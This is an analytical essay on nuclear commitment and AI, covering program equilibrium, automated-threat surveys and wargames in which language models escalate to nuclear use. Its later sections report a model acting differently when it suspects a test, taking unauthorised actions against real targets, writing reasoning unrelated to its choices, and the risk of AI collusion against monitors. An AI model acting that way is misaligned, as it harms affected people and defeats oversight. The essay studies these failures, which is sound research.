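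In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, both affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control for Biden, describes this as the same sentence appearing in both governments' accounts of a meeting, rather than an agreement. By 2026 the Pentagon said its policy had not changed, and Congress had restated the need for human safeguards. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the progress modest. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that governments still have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold each other to the principle. In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts appealed in Rome for governments to act.

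Unless the terms are defined, a government could keep such a promise while leaving much of the judgement to a computer. In the 1980s the KGB had a program called VRYAN, which compared Soviet and American strength and was meant to warn leaders when they needed to strike first. It could not launch anything, but Horowitz and colleagues describe how intelligence officers tended to supply data that fitted their leaders' fears, which the program's results then reinforced. The American pledge is broader than the statement with China and might cover a program of this kind, because it mentions "informing" decisions as well as executing them.

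An opponent would also find it difficult to verify that a government has kept a promise not to install a launch machine.

Russia has made no comparable pledge. McGuire thinks Russia has a stronger reason to automate than the United States does, because its leaders are less confident that their officers would carry out a launch order, especially after an attack had killed the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz, who have tested automated threats in surveys, worry that a government might also use such a system to support an invasion. Yet Russia could probably accept a loosely worded pledge without giving up Perimeter. In most accounts, an officer in a bunker still has to decide whether to fire the command rockets, and there is no agreement on whether that is enough human control.

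## Computer programs that commit to each other, 2004 to 2026

A launch machine cannot deter an enemy who cannot know what its software would do. Game theorists have studied the opposite case, in which each side lets a computer program decide for it and each program can read the other's code before either acts. Schelling's house buyer could only bind himself and hope that the seller had not done the same, but a program that can read its opponent's code can make its commitment depend on what the opponent has committed to.

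### Cooperating with a copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) applied this idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Each player in this game does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The first meeting in Myerson's example was such a game. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 2 if both defected, and if only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got 0.

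Suppose each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Tennenholtz's program compares the other player's program with its own text. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. The table shows how A does when B submits this program.

| A submits | A's action | B's action | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| "Always defect" | Defect | Defect | 2 |
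| "Always cooperate" | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| The same program with an extra space | Defect | Defect | 2 |

Either player would lose at least 1 by submitting a different program, so the two identical programs form a Nash equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. Defecting while B cooperates would still earn A 5, but A cannot get that payoff, because a program that defects has a different text and B's program will defect against it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

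The last row of the table shows the weakness of exact matching. If two companies independently wrote programs that do the same thing, the programs could still defect because of one differently named variable. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle".

### Working out what the other program will do

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces the comparison of program texts with a search for a proof. Its program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate even if their texts differ, although each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that *if* a certain statement has a proof, the statement is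 true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it has a proof, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate.

Such a program is also hard to cheat, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They settled what happens when a suspicious program, which defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate, meets a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns any proof one could find into an equally long proof for the other. Their searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the two programs take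 opposite actions. The suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, which gives it 5 and the trusting program 0.

Proofs about ordinary software are hard to find. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simpler program. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, the program cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. Suppose the probability is 5 per cent. When two of these programs meet, they start a chain of simulations that stops after 20 steps on average, always at a program that cooperates. An opponent that always defects gets 5 one time in twenty and 2 otherwise, for an average of 2.15, so it would do better to cooperate and get 3.

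In practice, programs that tried to analyse each other's code did badly. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

### What conditional commitments can achieve

People can make commitments that depend on other commitments without using a computer. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) credit Schelling with the idea that players can gain by binding themselves. Their example is a divorcing couple who hire lawyers. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If the lawyers know each other's types, neither spouse can do better than to hire a flexible one, and the couple reach a settlement they could not have reached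 on their own.

Carelessly written conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment respond to the other side's commitment rather than to the resulting action.

They then prove that in any two-player game with finitely many options, conditional commitments can lead in equilibrium to any outcome, or any lottery over outcomes, that gives each player at least what he could secure if the other did his worst. In Chicken, a driver can always hold his loss to 1 by yielding. Commitments can therefore lead to both drivers yielding, or to either one winning. They can also lead to a lottery in which the drivers crash one time in ten and otherwise both yield, because each loses 1 on average, and a driver who departed from it would lose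 at least as much. The theorem does not predict which of these outcomes the players will reach. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the players would need a good deal of coordination, which people usually manage by talking before they sign a contract.

### The race to commit

In Chicken, using a program that always holds is equivalent to pulling off the steering wheel. The table compares this program with two others. One reads its opponent's code and chooses the move that gives it the highest payoff. The other is Tennenholtz's program adapted to Chicken, which yields to an exact copy of itself and holds against everything else. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

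| | B always holds | B gives its best reply | B yields only to a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A always holds** | −10, −10 | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| **A gives its best reply** | −1, +1 | No clear answer | −1, +1 |
| **A yields only to a copy** | −10, −10 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The adaptable program loses to both stubborn ones. A program that always holds wins against an opponent who reads it while still able to change course, but if both players submit it, they will crash.

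Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this gives each side a reason to hurry. He considered agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, and so do not care whether someone has put them in a bad position on purpose. Such an agent gives way to anyone who has already committed, so its opponents want to commit first. The agent therefore has a reason to commit before they do, perhaps without finding out what they have done. Kokotajlo worried that advanced AI systems that can modify themselves might commit too soon and bring about a disaster.

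Choosing whether to commit at once or wait is another game of Chicken. If one driver commits and the other waits, the first gets +1 and the second gets −1. If both commit at once, each gets −10, and if both wait and then agree to yield, each gets 0. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the power to commit only moves the contest to an earlier stage. Kokotajlo's argument has no formal model, and he described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held". The race also requires commitments that an opponent can see and believe.

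Lewis Hammond and colleagues raise a related worry in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). AI agents that can bind themselves more firmly may find it easier to cooperate, but also to extort others, and a mistaken commitment may be hard to undo.

Conditional commitments are one possible remedy. If two drivers both submit a program that yields only to a copy of itself, each gets 0 and neither gains by switching programs. But this program crashes into anyone who never yields, and more flexible versions have trouble with opponents who have a different idea of a fair compromise. Suppose two states are dividing a territory worth 100, and one state's program rejects anything below 60 while the other's rejects anything below 50. Neither demand is outrageous, but together they add up to 110, so the two states will fight.

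*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence, at first argued that an agent could escape the race by committing before it simulated its opponent. Its author then reported a "potentially fatal flaw", and now claims only that the proposal might prevent disaster when demands overlap slightly.

Conditional commitments may also help when players have private information, which in Fearon's account can cause wars. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* models players who can reveal what they know on conditions that depend on the other side. It gives examples where this makes a fully efficient outcome possible but unconditional disclosure does not.

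### Making failed threats cheaper

Other researchers accept that some threats will fail and try to reduce the damage. A safe Pareto improvement changes how a conflict plays out so that every side does at least as well as it would otherwise. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that first compute the default outcome. If both programs name the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out; otherwise they keep the default. For example, two drivers heading for a crash that each values at −10 might both name a scrape that each values at −5.

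This helps only if the drivers do not become bolder. If each still holds one time in ten, his average loss falls from 0.1 to 0.05. But if both take the milder crash into account, they hold one time in five, as in Slantchev's version of the game, and each loses 0.2 on average.

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement designed to leave everyone's behaviour as it was. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, imagine that Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is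 unharmed.

Alice has to believe that the agent treats both threats alike. Bob has a reason to secretly tell the agent to ignore the harmless threat, and if Alice suspects this, she will go back to the advertisements.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested several ways of giving language models a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios and older models such as GPT-4. Explaining the goal to the model worked poorly. Extra training worked well, as did a three-step method in which the model identifies a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and answers the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. Because the model can't tell at the last step that the real threat is harmless, it has no reason to treat it more lightly. The tests measured how the target of a threat responds, but not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal, which is the harder part.

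### Language models that read and write strategies

Language models have made it practical to experiment with readable strategies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and telltale names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code.

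That is good enough for many purposes but not for Chicken. Suppose B is as likely to hold as to yield, and A reads B's code correctly 88 per cent of the time in either case. If A reads that B will yield, there is still a 12 per cent chance that B will hold. A should hold only if that chance is below 10 per cent, so it should yield whatever it reads. Newer models may read code more reliably, but they would need to be more reliable still if the disaster were worse.

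Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs to play against each other over ten rounds. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round, and the models then relied more on what had happened in earlier rounds. Models told to deceive wrote some programs mainly to mislead, but did not score much better than their opponents. The models could rewrite their programs after every round, so each program committed its model for only one round.

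In Glass's game, players write their strategies in ordinary English instead of code, and a language model reads both and decides whether one player shares a sum of money with the other or keeps it all. Of nine strategies, the most successful was to share with anyone who would share back, and the least successful was to always take everything. When both players used the winning strategy, its rule allowed them either to both share or to both take everything, and the language model chose sharing. Writing strategies in English avoids the problem of exact matching, but the model may misread them.

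*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on four games similar to the prisoner's dilemma. All except the oldest defected almost every time. The models achieved about 80 per cent of the gain from full cooperation when they could sign contracts that attached payments to particular actions, and about 70 per cent when they could hand the decision to a mediator with a published plan.

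In each of these experiments, the researchers' software made sure the players did what their programs, documents or contracts specified. Two governments or companies would have no such software to enforce their commitments to each other.

### Which program is running?

A language model cannot be read the way Tennenholtz's program can. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can yet tell from them whether it would hold or yield. Its behaviour also depends on the instructions it receives, so two copies with identical weights may act differently. A model could write a short, clear program and hand its decision over to that, but the commitment would bind only to the extent that the owner could not overrule the program.

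An opponent might test the model instead, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests can deter cheating only if the tested program cannot tell them from the real situation. They also prove, more generally, that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, any equilibrium in which each player submits a single program leads to an outcome that was already an equilibrium of the ordinary game. Both sides therefore still defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and in Chicken a program that supposedly never swerves is no more convincing than a driver's promise not to swerve.

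Partial information can be enough for cooperation, though. In one of their simulations with eight simple programs, a program cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least 80 per cent to facing a suitable partner. When the available signals removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about which program the opponent was, every equilibrium ended in mutual defection. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. We can infer little from the exact threshold about language models, which are far more complicated. Duclaux and colleagues also warn that such cooperation could let AI systems collude when they are supposed to check each other.

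An owner who regrets a commitment can retrain the model, replace it or change its instructions, and an opponent who inspected it the day before may not know. The owner of a launch system like Perimeter can also back out if he can switch it off. The possibility of backing out weakens a threat but does not always make it ineffective. In the attack game, an attacker who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the owner would replace the program in time still faces a 20 per cent chance of retaliation, more than twice what is needed to deter an attack. Retraining may take days, but an owner can change an instruction in seconds, so the commitment is firmest when the program acts too fast for its owner to intervene. Mistakes are also hardest to stop in that case.

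Special hardware could help an opponent check what is running, through a method called remote attestation. Some processors compute a digital fingerprint of the software they have loaded and sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An opponent who knows the fingerprint of the agreed program can compare the two. But the opponent has to trust the manufacturer, and the owner has both the chip and a motive to tamper with it. In 2018 researchers used a flaw called Foreshadow to extract such keys from Intel processors, and anyone with a key can forge the signature. Even a genuine signature shows only that a program is running on a certain chip, not that the chip controls any missiles or that the owner will not unplug it.

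Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that contracts on the Ethereum blockchain can inspect each other, as program equilibrium requires. The owner usually cannot change a contract after publishing it, unless he built in a way to do so. A smart contract could hold the $5,000 that Schelling's house buyer stakes against himself, in place of a person whom the seller could bribe to cancel the bet. But somebody would have to enter the sale price, and the seller could bribe that person.

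A smart contract can also take only what its owner has deposited. To make a threat of nuclear retaliation believable in the attack game, the defender would have to stake more than 9, the difference between losing an ally and suffering a nuclear war. No government could deposit enough money for its loss to outweigh that difference.

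## Experiments on automated threats and on AI models in crises, 2023 to 2026

Khrushchev told an American diplomat in 1959 that Soviet rockets would fly automatically, but no government is known to have backed a demand with a working automatic launch system. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore used surveys to test whether people would believe such a threat. Between September 2023 and October 2024, they described an imaginary crisis to two samples of the British public and to 117 members of Parliament, then asked what Russia would do and what Britain should do.

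### An invasion of Estonia

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still governs Russia, and his army has invaded Estonia, which Britain and the rest of NATO have promised to defend. Putin announces that if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there, Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In one version, Putin would make the final decision, while in the other, an AI system would launch the weapon automatically as soon as Russian early-warning systems detected a NATO missile or strike aircraft.

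The threat looks like deterrence, but Schwartz and Horowitz point out that it could also count as compellence, since NATO would have to abandon a promise it had already made. Either way, Putin would be using a nuclear threat to protect a conquest, which Sechser and Fuhrmann would expect to fail.

The first study had 800 respondents, about half of whom read each version. Automation raised by 12.3 percentage points their average estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. It also made them somewhat less willing for NATO to cross it, with 20 per cent strongly opposing British strikes when a machine would decide, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin would. But between 42 and 47 per cent still supported the strikes, perhaps because of Britain's treaty obligation or because they thought Putin was bluffing. In Ellsberg's terms, raising someone's estimate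 of a risk by 12 points changes his decision only if his critical risk lies between the old estimate and the new one.

The first study's wording may have contributed to this result, since it stressed that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, whereas a real system might well have an override. In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz ran a second study of about 1,060 people, without that sentence or its counterpart in the other version. These respondents also thought the automated threat was more likely to be carried out, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

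Automating a threat seems to have had few drawbacks for the country making it. In the first study, automation did not significantly increase support for military spending or reduce support for nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a nuclear threat, automated or not, had already moved opinion about as far as it would go.

### Members of Parliament

The third study, in October 2024, used the milder wording. Each MP first read a version in which Putin only vaguely warned NATO not to strike, then read both nuclear threats in random order. The table gives the averages from an earlier draft of the article, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025). These averages agree with the published text, which puts the MPs' estimate of the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent for both nuclear threats.

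| | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO strikes | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to striking, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of nuclear use by mistake if NATO does not strike | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation hardly changed the MPs' estimate of the danger, but support for striking was about nine percentage points lower when a machine would decide, a net change of about ten people in a sample of 117. On the seven-point scale, automation increased opposition by 0.18, less than half the increase when Putin mentioned nuclear weapons at all. The public also responded strongly to an explicit threat. In the first study, 35 per cent thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after a nuclear threat of either kind.

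Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, which they did not test, for how a threat could work better without being more believable. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. They may then have preferred the limited loss from backing down, much as Pascal recommended believing in God in case he exists.

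Ellsberg's formula does not account for this kind of caution. Under it, an MP who puts the risk at 39 per cent should make the same choice as one who thinks it equally likely to be 19 or 59, since the average is the same. The explanation works only if people dislike not knowing the odds, and not just the odds themselves. In 1961 Ellsberg used bets on coloured balls in urns to show that many people do.

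The other explanation is that an unprecedented machine would give MPs a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Schelling had advised bargainers to help an opponent find such an excuse, and a machine might provide one without the threatener having to devise it.

### Accidents and assurances

Schwartz and Horowitz also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO did not cross the line. In the first study, automation raised the public's estimate by more than 13 points. The MPs' estimate rose by only about two points, which could be due to chance. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may be more confident that a government would test such a system properly before using it.

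They add that fear of an accident might help the threatener, because it gives the target another reason to back down. This may not work, because a mistaken launch can also happen after NATO has complied, just as Schelling's gunman may shoot a man who has stopped. With the payoffs of that example, an extra 12.3 per cent chance of a shot if the man steps lowers his average result by 1.35, and an extra 13 per cent chance if he stops lowers it by 1.3. The two changes almost cancel out, so the machine gives the man hardly any more reason to stop. Fear of accidents would help Putin only if people expected him to switch the machine off once NATO gave in.

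The MPs seem to have had little confidence that compliance would keep Britain safe. They put the chance of a mistaken launch at more than one in four even with Putin in charge. They estimated that striking would add about 12 percentage points to the danger if Putin decided and about 11 if a machine did.

### A machine known to be on

In the story respondents read, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the launch system was on, which left out the problem of verifying what an opponent's software will do. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about the machine could weaken its effect. If respondents saw only a one in four chance that it was on, and discounted the threat in proportion, the 12.3-point effect in the first study would shrink to about three points.

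They suggest that a government could demonstrate its system, announce it publicly so that backing down would be embarrassing, or describe it privately to the target. A demonstration could prove that the system works, but not that it would stay on.

The surveys are therefore best treated as evidence of what an automated threat could achieve if its target already believed the machine existed. Even then, they are weak evidence of how a cabinet would decide when facing real missiles, and they do not show whether a leader would dare to switch such a system on.

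### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Other researchers have put AI models in the role of leaders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran wargames between invented countries, with language models making the decisions. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That year Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could respond more aggressively than the experts, and their responses changed with details of the scenario.

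Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in much longer games to see whether they would make threats, keep their word and notice when others broke theirs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

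On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do, and then chose what it would actually do. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The software gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
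|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Moves that matched the announcement | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Moves more aggressive than announced | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Moves milder than announced | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |

Payne reports that at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. This figure may be slightly too high, because it is based on the number assigned to each option. A threat to destroy cities has a higher number than a limited nuclear strike, so a model that only made the threat would still seem to count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three times when a model threatened strategic attack before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

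All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents. Whenever a model took a step at the nuclear level, the software could replace it with one up to three steps higher. The chance of this was between 5 and 15 per cent, depending on how risky the model had judged the situation to be. This feature resembles the die in Schelling's version of chess, and it caused accidents in 86 per cent of the games.

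Only the player that had an accident knew the move was unintended, and its opponent saw just a more aggressive move. In Schelling's theory, by contrast, the danger of losing control frightens an opponent who can see it. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent probably now saw it as more reckless than it was, and that it would use this "madman" impression to keep its gains.

### Threats that arrived too late

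Overall, the models did what they had announced about 70 per cent of the time. Payne finds that Claude's moves matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but that it went further than it had announced in most of its moves at middle and high levels. On this reading, Claude built up trust while little was at stake and exploited it later.

Part of the pattern probably comes from how Payne measured it. A move counted as a match if it came within 50 points of the announcement. The conventional options lie close together on the scale, so a model could announce limited air strikes, order all-out conventional war, and still score a match. The nuclear options are much further apart, so a model that announced a nuclear test and instead threatened the enemy's forces with nuclear attack did not score a match, although it had moved up only one step.

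The models made 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". GPT-5.2 made 241 of them but often did not carry them out, and its opponents wrote that they no longer took its threats seriously. In 27 per cent of cases, the opponent chose a milder move on the next turn. Payne concludes that threats failed more often than they worked.

This is a poor test of deterrence. If a model threatened to retaliate against any further advance and its opponent stayed where it was, the threat might have succeeded, but Payne would count it as a failure. The figure is closer to a success rate for compellence, and it would be more informative alongside the rate at which models stepped down without being threatened. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often opponents stepped down in response to moves at or above the level of first nuclear use, 18 per cent in one place and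 14 per cent in another.

The timing creates a larger problem. Both models moved at once, and neither could read the other's announcement until the following turn. A conditional threat might still influence later turns, but an announcement about the present turn arrived with the move it described. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly acted with restraint for 18 turns against Gemini. On the nineteenth, while Gemini was expecting a conventional attack, GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint, but it had announced exactly the strikes it chose, and Gemini could not read that announcement in time.

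The rules also gave the models no way to commit themselves. A model could not give up an option or stake something it would lose by backing down, so its announcements put nothing at risk except, perhaps, its reputation. Payne's tournament can show how often models keep their word when they are free to break it. Testing whether a model could bind itself would require a game in which it could give up the option of backing down.

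### What the game rewarded

Payne's game was closer to zero-sum than Schelling thought real conflicts were, because its main measure was territory, and whatever one side gained the other lost. On each turn, the side that made the more aggressive move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a side that got far enough ahead won.

In Payne's tournament, nuclear fighting wore down the forces of both sides, but the rules treated it as mutual destruction only if both chose all-out war on the same turn. A model that reached all-out war alone could win, as GPT-5.2 did against Gemini. The models therefore had much less reason to hold back than players in the attack game, where each side loses 10 in a nuclear war, whoever starts it.

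Another rule gave threats to destroy cities less weight until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne included it to represent the gap between talking about nuclear war and fighting one. The rule made a first nuclear strike more useful, because threats made after it gained more territory. The models did not see the formulas, but they could see how the territory changed after each turn.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the rules help explain it. Conceding meant choosing an option with a low number, which would normally lose territory. There was also no settlement that both sides could prefer to fighting on, though Fearon thinks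 states can almost always find one.

The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the models were told that backing down would make allies defect. In another, they were told that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Peace, which both countries prefer in Schelling's game of surprise attack, was not a possible outcome. Gemini's all-out attack on the fourth turn was roughly what its instructions recommended.

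The models' talk of madness also had a source in the script, which described one leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. A model playing him might well write that unpredictability was useful. Payne answers that every model played both leaders, and that the three behaved very differently with the same profiles. By his count, Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of its turns, Claude on 14 per cent and GPT-5.2 on none. This is a good reason to think that the models differ from one another, but it is not evidence of how aggressive any of them would be under other rules.

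In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually avoided nuclear escalation and lost. In games with one, the highest move it typically made rose from preparing nuclear weapons to threatening cities, and it won six games out of eight. On the last turn of one game, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance of all six of its wins falling in the deadline games. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, some of them about national survival, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

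Other conclusions rest on very few games. Payne argues that a crisis may get worse faster when both sides believe each other's threats, citing a game in which Claude played itself. That game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself, both sides also had high credibility, but the game lasted all 40 turns without nuclear use.

### Asking the same question five times

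Payne hoped for larger tournaments and expected newer models to replace these three soon. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about crises, and asked eight models to recommend one of a fixed set of responses. They put different countries in the same situation, added sentences that increased the pressure, and posed each version five times with the options in random order. This produced about 380,000 answers.

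In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

This looks very different from nuclear use in 95 per cent of Payne's games, but each of those games had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If every decision carried a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of the games would include it. The length of the games may therefore explain much of the difference. The rules, the instructions and the other model's reactions could account for the rest.

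All five attempts gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. This is far more agreement than random choice among five options would produce (about one question in 625), but still much too little for an opponent to predict what a model will do. An opponent who tested the model once and saw it hold back would have learned rather little about what it would do next time.

Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models more likely to choose a nuclear option. Payne's scenarios contained much language of this kind. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that this may or may not be a mistake, since a sensible strategy for one country could be bad for another. They also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommend a nuclear strike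 far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

These results make it hard to speak of what "a model" would do in a crisis. Its behaviour depends on the country it represents, the wording of its instructions and sometimes chance. Jensen and colleagues stress that they do not want models to make nuclear decisions. They worry more about the advice that reaches the people who do. (Unlike Schwartz and Horowitz, they count Russia among the states that have promised human control in some form.)

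### Models that suspect a test

A model may also notice that it is in an experiment, which is a further weakness of any study of this kind. The names State Alpha and State Beta make it fairly obvious that nobody will die. People who would never start a war will launch missiles in a board game, and nobody treats this as evidence of how they would behave in government.

Newer models seem to notice more often that they are being tested. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which investigators looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. They linked such signs to a particular choice the model made in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic, which makes the models, gave almost no indication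 of how the awareness had changed their behaviour, or even in which direction.

A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects someone to judge it, or worse because it expects no consequences. Suppose a model would launch nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of crises it thought were real and 30 per cent of those it thought were games. If it recognised the tests as games, it would launch in 30 per cent of them and seem far more dangerous than it is. Another model with these rates reversed would launch in only 2 per cent of the tests, although it would do so in 30 per cent of crises it thought were real. Someone who saw only the test results could not tell how either model would behave in a real crisis.

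A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs during an assessment of its hacking skills by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the model often wrote that its targets were simulated and gave bad reasons for this.

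If the first model in the example mistook one in four real crises for a game, it would launch in 9 per cent of real crises instead of 2 per cent. A simulation result can therefore matter even if the model knew it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even in such cases. On that view, the nuclear strikes in Payne's games deserve some attention, although the rules encouraged them. The strikes show what these models may do when they believe that nothing real is at stake, and a model may mistakenly believe this in a real crisis.

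Reading a model's reasoning may not solve the problem, because a model may write reasons that have little to do with its choice, even if it writes them before choosing. Payne relied on about 780,000 words of such reasoning to argue that the models were deceiving each other on purpose. He made them write their assessments before they chose a move so that they could not simply invent reasons afterwards. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that let people or other AI systems monitor a model were weakening.

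A government that let an enemy watch its AI system respond to a simulated attack would face the same difficulty, because the system might recognise that the attack wasn't real.
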